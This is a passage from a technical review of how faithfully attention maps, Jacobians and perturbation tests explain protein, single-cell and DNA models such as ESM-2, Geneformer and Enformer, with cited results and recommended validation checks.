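Contacts can also be read from the model's response to mutations. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, call their method the categorical Jacobian. They change the amino acid at each position to every alternative, run the model each time, and record how its output changes at every position. The output is a set of logits, one score per amino acid, which softmax turns into probabilities. If x is the original sequence and x(i→a) is the sequence with amino acid a at position i, each entry is

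J(i, a, j, b) = logit of b at position j given x(i→a) − logit of b at position j given x

This gives a 20 × 20 table of numbers for each pair of positions. Zhang and colleagues reduce each table to one score by centring the numbers and taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They then make the scores symmetric and apply the average product correction, as Rao and colleagues did with attention, and no step in the method requires a known structure.

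Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% of the top L/2 long-range pairs from the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 were contacts. A linear model fitted to each protein's relatives reached 67%. ESM-2's contact head, a supervised predictor that takes attention matrices as input, reached 87%. These figures aren't comparable with ESM-1b's because they use a looser definition of contact, with a limit of 10 angstroms.

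Very small changes to the input hardly affected the output, and contact accuracy improved as the changes grew. Replacing the amino acid outright gave the best result. Low agreement between attention and gradients in such a model could therefore be due to a problem with the gradients.

The categorical Jacobian is a perturbation test that changes only one amino acid at a time, so it can miss amino acids that compensate for each other. Testing every combination is impractical. Tsui and Aghazadeh point out in *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models* that n sites require 20ⁿ sequences, which is about 10 trillion for ten sites.

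### Attention compared with the Jacobian

Thorstenson compared the two methods on the same models. He selected the ten best heads using ten proteins with known structures, averaged the heads' corrected maps, and tested the average on 29 other proteins. He excluded proteins that closely resembled ESM-2's training data. For the 650-million-parameter model, the precision of the top L/2 long-range pairs was 45.9% for the ten-head average, 39.6% for the best single head and 36.9% for the Jacobian.

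The Jacobian's precision was 73.3% on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' collection, which may have been in the model's training data. Thorstenson attributes the difference partly to overlap with the training data and partly to the filtered proteins being harder. The exact size of attention's lead is uncertain because there were only 29 test proteins, but attention also led in three other models tested on the same set.

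As with CLASTER and the CRISPRi data, the more precise score isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. If the Jacobian ranks a pair of amino acids highly but they don't touch, the contact test counts this as an error, even though the model's output responds to the mutation. Thorstenson goes too far in suggesting that the Jacobian merely reconstructs what the attention patterns already represent, because his tests measure agreement with protein structure.

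His measurement of overlap is more relevant to faithfulness. Of the pairs that appeared in at least one method's top L/2 list, about 59% appeared in both. Because the lists are equal in length, they share about 74% of their entries. In a protein of 300 amino acids, two random lists would share about 0.4%. For pairs with high attention in the selected heads, a mutation at one position therefore usually causes a noticeable change in the output at the other.

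This is good evidence that attention can point to distant amino acids that the model uses. However, it applies to ten heads selected using known structures and corrected for background, which is very different from averaging all 88 matrices, as in the HNRNPA1 map. About a quarter of the pairs on each list were missing from the other, so even this carefully prepared map is an imperfect guide to the model's strongest responses.

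### Amino acids outside the contact

A predicted contact can depend on amino acids that the map doesn't highlight. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of segments, each 11 amino acids long, that ESM-2 predicted to touch, and hid the rest of the protein. They then gradually revealed the amino acids on the outer side of each segment and recorded when the contact head predicted the contact again.

The model recovered half of the contacts between segments more than 100 positions apart once about 30 residues were visible on each side. Revealing these flanking residues was about 2.5 times as effective as revealing the same number at random. The change was often abrupt. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices (centred on positions 225 and 421) when 13 flanking residues were visible on each side, but recovered the contact completely when 14 were visible.

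The two helices were fully visible in both cases, so their own amino acids cannot explain the difference. The contact head calculates its score from attention weights, so a large weight between the helices does contribute to the predicted contact. But that weight depends on residues elsewhere, and a reader who looked only at the two helices would miss the residue that made it large.

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) traced two sharp rises in contact recovery inside ESM-2. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raised the contact recovery score from 0.02 to 0.58. One of these residues, at position 133, lies 48 positions from the centre of the nearer segment. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more residues raised the score from 0.06 to 0.86.

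They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's vectors as a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the model on the sequence that produced the contact, replaced the values of chosen units with their values from the sequence that did not, and measured how much of the contact prediction remained. Keeping 0.022% of the unit–position combinations in MetXA and 0.015% in TOP2 was enough to preserve 70% of the recovery score.

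Many of the important units in an early layer responded to short patterns of amino acids. One became active at position 131 only when the isoleucine two positions later was visible. Some units in later layers depended on these early units and responded to whole families of protein domains. The model thus seems to recognise the kind of protein from local patterns and use that to predict a contact elsewhere in the chain. This process combines information over long distances, but a map of the contact shows only the result.

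Both proteins were chosen because their predictions change abruptly, so they may not be typical. Hiding most of a protein also creates an unusual input, and the full sequence may contain other evidence for the same contact. The experiments show that outside residues can be decisive, but not how often they are when nothing is hidden.

An accurate explanation of a contact prediction can still be wrong about the protein, because the prediction itself can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region because of how the cell edits RNA. For a myoglobin variant missing two helices, a structure predictor built on ESM-2 predicted almost the same shape as in the complete protein, which left a water-repelling surface exposed. Zhang and colleagues consider this fold improbable, but they had no laboratory structure of the variant to confirm that.

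### Attention on binding sites

Vig and colleagues also tested whether attention focuses on binding sites, the parts of a protein that attach to other molecules, including drugs. Binding sites made up 4.8% of positions. In ProtAlbert, 22 of the 768 heads directed more than half of their strong attention to binding sites, and the average was 19.8%. The best head in each of the three BERT-based models reached between 45.6% and 50.7%, compared with 15.1% for the best head in ProtXLNet.

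In one example, a TapeBert head gave the most attention to a glycine at position 27 of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to replicate. Protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs, bind there. The match is striking because the model was trained only on protein sequences, but Vig and colleagues picked this head because its attention matched known binding sites.

A match between a head's attention and a binding site doesn't show that the head has identified a drug target, because these models receive no information about any drug. Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites attract attention because evolution conserves them, which makes them useful for recognising the type of protein. Other conserved positions could attract attention for the same reason. One TapeBert head directed 49% of its strong attention to binding sites and 64% to positions that the cell chemically modifies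 after making the protein, so a peak in this head's attention could mark either kind of position.

Some heads also specialise in particular amino acids. If an amino acid is common in binding sites, a head that attends to it everywhere will attend to binding sites more than the background rate. Vig and colleagues compared their results with a model whose attention weights they had shuffled, but shuffling removes preferences for both amino acids and binding sites, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

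A stronger test would use a network that takes both a protein and a drug as input and predicts how tightly they bind. Researchers could then check whether the attention peak moves when the drug changes, and whether mutating the highlighted residues changes the predicted binding more than mutating other residues. Allosteric sites, where binding in one place alters the protein's behaviour in another, would be a harder test. The two places need not touch, so finding contacts does not show that attention can link them.

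Laboratory mutation data can be used to test function without relying on contacts. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* (2025) examines epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on the rest of the sequence. It compares protein language models' scores with experiments that measure the effects of many mutations, and reports that the models capture epistasis without being trained on such experiments. Because the comparison uses the models' outputs, it supports studying how sites interact through the models' responses to mutations, but it does not show whether attention weights identify the same interactions.

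## Gene networks read from single-cell models

Researchers also use attention weights to infer which genes regulate which others. The best-known models for this, scGPT and Geneformer, take measurements of gene expression in single cells as input, not DNA or protein sequences. Because this input does not include each gene's position on its chromosome, studies of these models can test what attention weights measure but not whether the weights become less reliable over long distances along the DNA.

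### A cell as a list of genes

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA from each gene in each of thousands of cells. Geneformer turns one cell's counts into a list of the genes that cell expresses, ordered by expression level, which is scaled so that genes highly active in every cell don't always come first. *Mouse-Geneformer* (2025), which describes a version for mice, calls these lists "cellular sentences". During training, Geneformer learns to predict hidden genes from the rest of the list. scGPT also gives each gene its own token, but takes the expression level as a separate input. The later Geneformer paper *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (2026) says that Geneformer's developers trained the original model on about 30 million cells so that it could make predictions about gene networks where data are scarce.

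An attention weight in these models links two genes in one cell. *scPRINT* (2025) describes how to turn Geneformer's weights into a network. Researchers first average the heads within each cell. Because a cell's list contains only the genes it expresses, they place the result in a table of all genes, then average over cells to get one edge score for each pair of genes.

A transcription factor's level carries information about the genes it controls, so a model that predicts hidden genes should learn to attend from one to the other. This is the argument for reading edge scores as regulation, and two recent reviews, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* and *Foundation models in omics research*, present attention as a way to infer regulatory networks. But two genes controlled by the same factor also carry information about each other, although neither regulates the other, and training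 does not clearly favor attention to the regulator.

### Predicting which genes respond

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested whether edge scores could recover regulatory links from a curated database and predict which genes change expression after a CRISPR experiment alters a particular gene's activity. A score can succeed at one task and fail at the other. For example, a transcription factor may regulate a gene whose expression barely changes when the factor is silenced, because other factors compensate.

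The main data for the prediction task come from a CRISPRi screen that silenced 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 K562 cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their edge scores in unaltered cells and computed the AUROC for picking out the genes that responded. He used layer 13 of an 18-layer Geneformer, which he chose beforehand because it recovered known links best in brain data. The mean AUROC across 280 silenced genes was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for the correlation between each gene's expression and that of the silenced gene.

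Three simple statistics did much better: the variance and mean of a gene's expression, and its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which sequencing detects none of its RNA. None of them requires a neural network, and each gives the same ranking regardless of which gene was silenced.

| Score | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
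| Variance | 0.88 | 0.866 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| The three statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The likely reason is that some genes respond detectably to almost anything. Changes are easier to detect in genes that are highly expressed and vary a lot, whether the silenced gene acts on them directly, indirectly or through general stress on the cell.

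Attention could still improve predictions when combined with the simple statistics that outperform it. To test this, Kendiukhov paired each of the 280 silenced genes with 1,999 others, giving 559,720 pairs, of which 2.8% showed a response. He trained one logistic regression on the three statistics and another on the statistics plus attention, then tested both on silenced genes excluded from training. Adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0. Adding correlation instead changed it by −0.002. Tree-based models and stricter divisions of the data gave much the same result. The largest gain in AUPRC was 0.009, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

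In the second screen, in RPE1 cells from the retina, attention clearly outperformed correlation but added almost nothing to the statistics. Kendiukhov concludes that attention was merely a better stand-in for them. Without this test, the result would have looked like evidence that Geneformer had learned regulation. In a smaller set of 77 perturbations in K562 cells, which he classes as CRISPRa (a method that activates genes), attention did worse than correlation, with an AUROC of 0.55 against 0.65.

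These baselines also apply to a more favourable result from *Central Dogma Transformer II*. Of the 100 genes that the model's attention linked most strongly to GFI1B, 28 were also among the 100 with the largest measured responses to silencing GFI1B. Two random lists of 100 drawn from the 2,361 genes would share about four. But if some genes respond to many perturbations, a list of the 100 most variable genes might also share far more than four with the measured list. The overlap of 28 is evidence of links specific to GFI1B only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap for the most variable genes.

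### Whether the task is a fair one

Attention adds nothing to the statistics, perhaps because it contains no information about specific gene pairs, or because such information hardly helps with the task. Kendiukhov acknowledges this ambiguity and stresses that the result does not rule out a weak signal for direct targets.

His simulation only partly addresses this. He generated expression data from an artificial network of 300 genes, 20 of them transcription factors, and checked whether scores for pairs of genes improved the predictions. They raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But he had standardised each gene's expression so that its variance did not indicate which genes were targets. The simulation therefore shows that the test detects a strong pairwise signal when gene statistics predict little, but not that it would detect a weak one when gene statistics alone already reach 0.895.

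To make the comparison fairer, Kendiukhov matched each gene that responded with five that did not but had similar means, variances and dropout rates. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells. A little of its signal remained, but it again added nothing to a regression on the statistics. Someone who wants to predict responses to a CRISPR experiment therefore gains nothing from these edge scores, though the results are weaker evidence that attention contains no regulatory information.

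### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one's weights recovered known regulatory links, then switched off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50. The AUROC stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, and none of the changes was significant. It should have dropped if the information that predicts responses were concentrated in those heads.

Switching off 20 random heads lowered the AUROC to 0.697. Switching off 50 changed it by only 0.0002, according to the supplement to the preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The drop with 20 heads may therefore have depended on which heads were drawn, though Kendiukhov takes it as proof that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

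The order of the layers may explain much of the rest. The starting AUROC of 0.704 was calculated from edge scores in layer 13. If Kendiukhov took the scores from the same layer after each intervention, changes to later layers could not have affected them. This would explain why switching off all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward part of layer 15, did not change the AUROC at all, while removing the feed-forward part of layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. Recovery of known links peaks at layer 15, so many of the top-ranked heads may also be in layers too late to affect the score.

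Even without this problem, the experiment would not measure faithfulness, because its outcome is how well the remaining attention weights match the CRISPR results. Kendiukhov measured changes in the model's own output only to check that his interventions had worked. Giving every gene equal weight in the ten top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as doing the same in ten random heads. Geneformer's predictions of hidden genes therefore seem to depend on these heads more than on most, even though the heads do not help predict the results of a CRISPR screen.

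The scGPT experiment is easier to interpret. Kendiukhov switched off heads in the running model, let the effects pass through all later layers, and measured how well the attention weights still recovered known regulatory links. Switching off the 20 top-ranked heads out of 96 lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, but these results varied so much between draws that the differences between top-ranked and random heads mean little. The information about regulatory links in scGPT therefore does not seem to depend on a few special heads.

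### Recovering known regulatory links

Attention does better on the database task, which uses TRRUST, a list of transcription factors and their targets. In K562 cells, the AUROC of Geneformer's edge scores for these links rose from 0.558 in the first layer to 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation. For physical interactions between proteins, the AUROC fell from 0.640 in the first layer to 0.525 in layer 15. Averaging over all layers would obscure this difference.

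Layer 13 ranked known targets above other genes with a mean AUROC of 0.654 across the nine transcription factors that had at least four known targets among the genes tested, and all nine scored above chance. In RPE1 cells, the mean across 54 factors was only 0.559, and scores varied widely between factors.

Part of this success may come from favouring well-connected genes. Some factors have many recorded targets, so a score that is high for all their pairs will do well without identifying any particular link. To estimate this effect, Kendiukhov shuffled the known links while keeping each gene's number of links the same. The edge scores from layer 13 had an average AUROC of 0.63 for the shuffled links and 0.66 for the real ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

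TRRUST is also an incomplete standard. On 500 brain cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.524 against it, while GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two methods designed to infer gene networks, had 0.523 and 0.526. Because these established methods also scored close to chance, attention's poor result is as much evidence against the database, or its fit to the tissue, as against the attention weights.

### Attention and co-expression

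The preprint's title states that attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". The evidence is that in scGPT and a small version of Geneformer, attention correlated with co-expression at 0.31 to 0.42, but not with known regulatory links. Even so, co-expression accounted for no more than 18% of the variation in the attention scores.

In the larger Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST links remained after he controlled for the correlation between the expression levels of the two genes in each pair. But when he removed everything that a broader set of expression measurements could predict, the AUROC for attention fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about three-quarters of the signal above chance. The AUROC for correlation scores fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. He explains the apparent conflict by arguing that the main confounder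 is the properties of individual genes, such as variance, rather than the co-expression of pairs.

If so, "attention is co-expression" is the wrong summary. The preprint's supplement states more carefully that attention captures some regulatory signals that are redundant with gene statistics. The published title is more cautious still and claims only that edge scores add nothing to gene statistics for predicting the targets of a perturbation, which is the claim the data support best.

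### Separating the cell states

Averaging over cells of different types could hide a link that exists in only one type. In kidney data, increasing the number of cells from 200 to 1,000 made scGPT's highest-scoring pairs match TRRUST less well in all nine runs. But hardly any of those pairs were in TRRUST to begin with, because the database contained only 51 links among about 3.7 million candidate pairs. The AUROC over all pairs improved from 0.86 to 0.93 with more cells.

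Kendiukhov's remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, groups similar cells, computes edge scores within each group, and combines the scores across groups, usually by taking the highest one for each gene pair. The published paper reports that this improved the recovery of known links in brain tissue by up to 1.85 times.

In the preprint's supplement, the 1.85-fold improvement comes from a simulation of 600 cells in six states, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. On blood cells with real cell-type labels, the improvement was 1.16-fold and not significant after correction for multiple testing. For Geneformer's actual attention weights on 497 brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, in layer 8, and there was no gain in layer 13, the best layer. The method as published also computes correlations within each group instead of attention scores. Separating cell states is a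 reasonable precaution, but these results don't establish a 1.85-fold improvement for real attention maps.

Kendiukhov is the sole author of both versions, which cover 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The code is public, and the central result, that edge scores add nothing to gene statistics, held in two large screens. The head experiments and the 1.85-fold improvement need an independent check more than that result does.

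### Attention rankings that run backwards

Kendiukhov's two tasks, like the contact tests in proteins, don't compare attention with what the model uses. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, but in a much smaller model and with data from whole blood instead of single cells.

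The data came from 76 people, 39 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis. Ali trained a graph attention network, in which each gene attends only to the genes it is connected to, to tell the two groups apart. Two genes were connected if their expression was strongly correlated or if a database listed an interaction between their proteins. Each network contained 300 genes and two attention layers, and the model averaged the genes' final vectors to make its prediction.

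Ali scored each gene by averaging the attention weights on all its connections, and compared these scores with permutation importance and SHAP. Permutation importance shuffles one gene's values among the held-out participants and measures how much the AUROC falls. SHAP replaces genes in many combinations and divides each prediction among the genes.

| Comparison | Rank correlation, all 475 genes | Rank correlation, top 100 genes |
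|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | −0.57 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | −0.41 |

Genes with high attention tended to have low importance as measured by permutation importance and SHAP. None of the 20 genes with the highest attention was among the top 20 for either method. The two methods agreed only weakly with each other, with a correlation of 0.27 and two genes in common among their top 20.

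The −0.57 correlation is hard to interpret because selecting genes from the top of two lists can itself produce a negative correlation. If two rankings of 475 genes were unrelated, the genes in the top 100 of at least one would still have a rank correlation of about −0.58. The figures for all 475 genes don't have this problem, so they are safer to quote.

Ali suggests that attention followed either a technical property of the samples, such as the total amount of RNA, or the connectivity of the graph. Several of the genes with the most attention correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell, which fits a technical cause better than a biological one. Connectivity is also plausible because the score averages attention weights. If attention were spread evenly, each connection would have a weight of 0.1 for a gene with 10 connections and 0.025 for a gene with 40, so the average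 would favour genes with few connections, whatever their effect on the prediction.

The classifier was weak. Its AUROC of 0.644 was not significantly better than the average of 0.613 for models trained on shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.327). Permutation importance measures whether a gene helps the model predict correctly. If the model's predictions are close to guesses, shuffling a gene's values can change them a lot without making them less accurate, and the gene would be scored as unimportant. SHAP measures changes in the prediction itself, so its correlation of −0.22 with attention is the closer test of faithfulness. Random error in the comparison scores should pull the correlations towards zero, so it does not readily explain why they are negative. But the model may have learned nothing about ADHD, so these correlations are weak evidence of how attention behaves in a model that predicts well.

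## How to check an attention map

To show that a region drove a prediction, researchers have to alter it in the input and measure how the output changes. Farooq and colleagues say the central problem in evaluating DNA models with very long inputs is showing that a network uses distant signals rather than merely having access to them. The order of the checks below matters because each one rules out an explanation that the previous one leaves open.

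### Turning a peak into a prediction

The first step is to write down a testable claim about what should happen if the peak is meaningful. The claim should specify the region, how it will be altered, the output to measure and the smallest change that counts. One such claim is that replacing the 2,000 letters around the peak with shuffled sequence lowers the predicted activity in K562 cells by at least 2%. Specifying the output is essential in Enformer because all tracks share the same attention weights.

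Researchers should decide what result would support their claim before they run the test, so that they can't adjust the threshold to fit the result. Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026) did this in *The Dark Regulome*, a study of Enformer and two DNA language models, Caduceus and HyenaDNA. They altered 30,448 stretches of non-coding DNA around 92 genes, one at a time, and measured each network's response. Before the analysis, they decided what would count as evidence that the responses reflect gene regulation. After correction for four simple sequence properties, the size of the response had to have a correlation of at least 0.15, in either direction, with membership in a catalogue of regulatory elements, in at least two of the three networks.

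The correlations were −0.018 for Caduceus, 0.015 for HyenaDNA and −0.100 for Enformer, so the claim failed. Because there were so many elements, Enformer's weak correlation still had a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁸, and anyone checking only for significance would have counted it as a success. Its negative sign means the catalogued elements had slightly smaller effects than their simple properties predicted.

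### Comparing the peak with matched regions

Altering almost any stretch of DNA changes the prediction slightly, so the change from altering an attention peak means little until we compare it with the changes from altering other regions. Those regions should match the peak in distance from the gene, length and composition, because each of these affects the size of the change whether or not the network attends to the region.

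Distance matters because Enformer's predictions depend more on DNA near the gene. An attention peak close to the gene would therefore affect the prediction more than regions drawn at random from the whole input, even if the attention there was meaningless.

Baranwal and colleagues show how much an element's length can affect a model's response. Among elements within 10 kilobases of a gene, Caduceus responded about 13 times as strongly to LTR retrotransposons, the remnants of ancient viruses, as to G-quadruplexes, short motifs that can fold into a four-stranded shape. But the retrotransposons averaged 326 letters and the G-quadruplexes 25. When the researchers divided each response by the element's length, all the classes of element were within 2.5% of one another, so the stronger total response to retrotransposons is not good evidence that they control these genes.

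Six simple features, including distance, length and the share of G and C, were enough to predict which elements would be among the 10% with the largest effects. The AUROC was 0.985 for Caduceus, 0.945 for HyenaDNA and 0.818 for Enformer. As with gene variance in the single-cell screens, a score is evidence of something more specific only if it beats this kind of baseline.

The scoring may explain part of the result for the two language models. Their score averages how well the network predicts each letter within 10 kilobases of the start site, including, as the formula is written, the letters that the researchers blanked out. A longer element would then lower the score more just because more letters are blanked out. Baranwal and colleagues also report that effects almost vanish beyond 10 kilobases, which is where the scored region ends, although they say that this drop-off with distance remained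 when they changed the region's size.

Matching should also cover how clustered the changes are, since a mismatch may have put attention at a disadvantage in the DNABERT mutation test.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network like Enformer has an attention peak 60 kilobases from a gene's start site, with eight times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Before testing the peak, the network's developers claim that altering the sequence there will lower the gene's predicted activity by at least 2%. They replace the 2,000 letters around the peak with shuffled sequence, repeat this 25 times, and find that predicted activity falls by an average of 3.0%.

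| Region altered | Attention, relative to an even share | Letters altered | Fall in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 60 kilobases | 8 | 2,000 | 3.0% |
| 19 random single bins | about 1 | 128 each | 0 to 0.6% |
| 19 matched regions | about 1 | 2,000 each | 1.1 to 5.2%, median 2.8% |
| Region at 15 kilobases | 0.7 | 2,000 | 18% |
| Peak and region at 15 kilobases together | – | 4,000 | 20.5% |

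The peak easily beats the random single bins, but they are much shorter. The matched regions are as long as the peak, lie 40 to 80 kilobases from the start site, and have a similar share of G and C. Eight of these 19 regions lower the prediction by at least 3.0%. If b of m matched regions have an effect at least as large as the peak's, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1)

which here is 9/20, or 0.45. Altering the peak does have an effect, but no more than altering ordinary DNA at that distance, so the high attention doesn't identify anything special about the region.

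Matched regions are scarce. Only 40 windows of 2,000 letters fit between 40 and 80 kilobases from the gene, counting both sides, and some will have the wrong composition. With 19 matched regions, the p-value can't fall below 0.05. Researchers can take more regions from other genes, but then they also need to match promoter strength, since Enformer's response to an enhancer depends on the promoter.

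### Looking for missed and redundant regions

Altering only the highlighted regions can reveal false peaks but not missed sources. In the invented example, the region at 15 kilobases has less than an even share of attention, yet altering it lowers the prediction by 18%. The developers would find it only by altering low-attention regions too. Enformer's input contains about 98 windows of 2,000 letters, so altering every window 25 times takes about 2,450 runs of the network. This is feasible for a few genes but takes a lot of computing for thousands.

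The next check is whether the peak matters only when another region is missing. If the peak and the region at 15 kilobases act independently and their effects multiply, altering both should leave 0.97 × 0.82, or 79.5%, of the prediction. In this invented example, the prediction falls by 20.5%, as expected, so there is no sign that either region compensates for the loss of the other. If it had fallen by 45%, the peak would have passed after all, provided that altering matched regions together with the one at 15 kilobases had no such effect.

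For Enformer, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the effects of the promoter, enhancer and surrounding sequence multiply. In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus and colleagues combined 89 promoters, 115 enhancers and 32 surrounding sequences in every possible way. Giving each promoter, enhancer and surrounding sequence a single strength and multiplying the three accounted for 77% of the variance in Enformer's predictions. The researchers had chosen enhancers with a notable predicted effect, so the rule may fit weaker enhancers less well.

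With 20 candidate regions, there are 190 pairs to alter. A faster way to find promising pairs is to alter one motif and measure how the importance scores of the others change. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* applies this idea to a network that predicts where the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. It reports several strong interactions between neighbouring motifs for the two proteins, and laboratory experiments had already shown that these proteins bind together. The network's input was only 1,000 letters long, so the study did not test distant pairs.

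### Planting a known signal

Real DNA contains many signals at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of distance. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, recommend a controlled alternative called global importance analysis. Researchers generate many sequences with randomised letters, insert the same pattern at position i in each, and compare the average predictions:

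importance = E[y | pattern at i] − E[y]

where y is the network's prediction and E is the average over the sequences. Because everything except the pattern varies at random, other signals tend to average out.

Koo and Ploenzke describe how researchers used this method on ResidualBind, a network that predicts which RNA sequences a protein binds. Changing single letters had shown that the network recognised UGCAUG, the binding motif of the protein RBFOX1, but earlier networks that predicted binding less well had also learned this motif. The researchers planted different numbers of motifs and found that the network added up the contributions of several copies. They also varied the gap between two copies and found that the network's predictions reflected how proteins obstruct each other when their binding sites are too close.

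The same design can add the attention measurements missing from the experiment in which Karollus and colleagues moved enhancers along Enformer's input. Researchers would insert an enhancer at several distances from a promoter and record both its attention weight and its effect on the prediction. Each sequence needs a real promoter, because Enformer's multiplicative behaviour implies that an enhancer has little effect where there is almost no activity to multiply.

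The choice of background sequences can bias the result. Completely random letters may be unlike anything in the training data. Koo and Ploenzke suggest shuffling real sequences, sometimes preserving the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters, or planting the pattern in real sequences that lack the signal.

Global importance analysis shows what a network can respond to on average. It doesn't show that the network used the enhancer in a particular gene's input, so the original peak still needs its own test. It also doesn't show what happens in the cell. Even AlphaGenome underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, so finding no effect in a network is poor evidence that an enhancer is inactive.

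### Repeating the training and reporting every case

Equally accurate networks can highlight different regions, so anyone drawing conclusions about the gene rather than about one trained network needs to know whether a peak passes these tests in most training runs.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of stability for every explanation method. To measure stability, researchers can vary the random seed, the settings or the training data, or repeat the procedure on an independent dataset. Stability alone isn't enough, because a map that always peaked at the centre of the input would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong.

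The recommendation on stability is part of a broader warning about cherry-picking, one of three common pitfalls Chen and colleagues list. They note that researchers often cherry-pick without meaning to mislead, by choosing their best examples for the figures. They recommend measuring agreement over the whole dataset and reporting the high scores that don't fit existing knowledge. They cite BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, as a good example because its developers reported all 51 motifs they found and explained which ones they kept for further analysis.

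Checking an attention map means testing the highest peak at every gene and publishing the share that pass. If researchers tested 500 meaningless peaks at a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 25 would pass by chance, enough to fill a figure with convincing examples.

The other two pitfalls are relying on a single explanation method and failing to connect its scores to biology. Chen and colleagues praise the Enformer study for comparing attention, gradients and perturbations. Using several methods is sensible, but their agreement is reassuring only if they don't share the same faults.

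### The faults of perturbation tests

Perturbation tests come closest to measuring model relevance directly, but the replacement sequence can have its own effects. Among 2,000 random letters, a given six-letter motif appears about once on average, counting both DNA strands. A random replacement may therefore remove one binding site and add another. Kurth and colleagues advise caution with random replacements for this reason. Averaging over many replacements, as Karollus and colleagues did with 25 shuffles, reduces the problem.

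Replacing letters with N avoids creating motifs but gives the network an unfamiliar input. Deleting the region shifts the rest of the sequence and changes the distances between other elements. The safest approach is to use several kinds of replacement and trust only results that hold for all of them. Baranwal and colleagues did this for 32 of their genes, using Ns, shuffled letters and random letters.

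The problem is smaller for networks that read chromatin measurements instead of DNA letters, because a measurement of zero can occur naturally. *Comparing machine learning methods predicting transcriptome from epigenome* describes a test that sets the measurement for one regulatory region at a time to zero and records the log ratio of the predictions before and after the change. Other replacement values gave consistent results.

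### The faults of gradients and LRP

Gradients miss effects where the network's response has levelled off, and they also pick up noise from the way networks encode DNA. The four numbers that encode each letter always add up to 1. Training includes no other totals, so the network may respond arbitrarily to them, but the gradient still includes the slope in the direction that changes the total.

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this part by subtracting the average of the four derivatives at each position. Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and the letter present is A. Gradient × input gives a score of 0.9, which makes the position look important. After subtraction, the derivatives are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, and the score falls to 0.1. The estimated effect of changing A to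 C is a fall of 0.2 both before and after the correction, so the large original score was mostly noise.

In the convolutional networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the gradient at 5 to 15% of positions pointed more than 60 degrees away from any direction that real DNA allows. The correction consistently improved the maps on artificial sequences with known motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it, which takes one line of code, but it doesn't fix saturation or other kinds of noise. It is unnecessary for in silico mutagenesis, because an altered sequence is still encoded DNA. The noise it removes matters especially when researchers add up absolute gradients over a long window, as in the HNRNPA1 example, because positive and negative errors can't cancel.

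LRP scores depend on the propagation rules. Suppose a layer multiplies a content value of 0.5 by a gate value of 4, and the product of 2 receives a relevance of 2. The rule that Kurth and colleagues used for DNABERT-2 assigns a relevance of 1 to each factor. A rule that treats the gate as a constant assigns the full 2 to the content value. Both rules preserve the total relevance, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right.

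When a token covers several letters, the analyst must also choose how to assign its score to them. Kurth and colleagues tried both giving every letter the token's full score and dividing that score equally among the letters. They found that using the full score agreed better with the maps from a convolutional network, although it doesn't preserve the total relevance. They suggest that dividing the score can dilute the relevance of the few letters that matter. Because an LRP map depends on choices like this, it needs the same comparison with matched regions as an attention map.

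### Using importance scores during training

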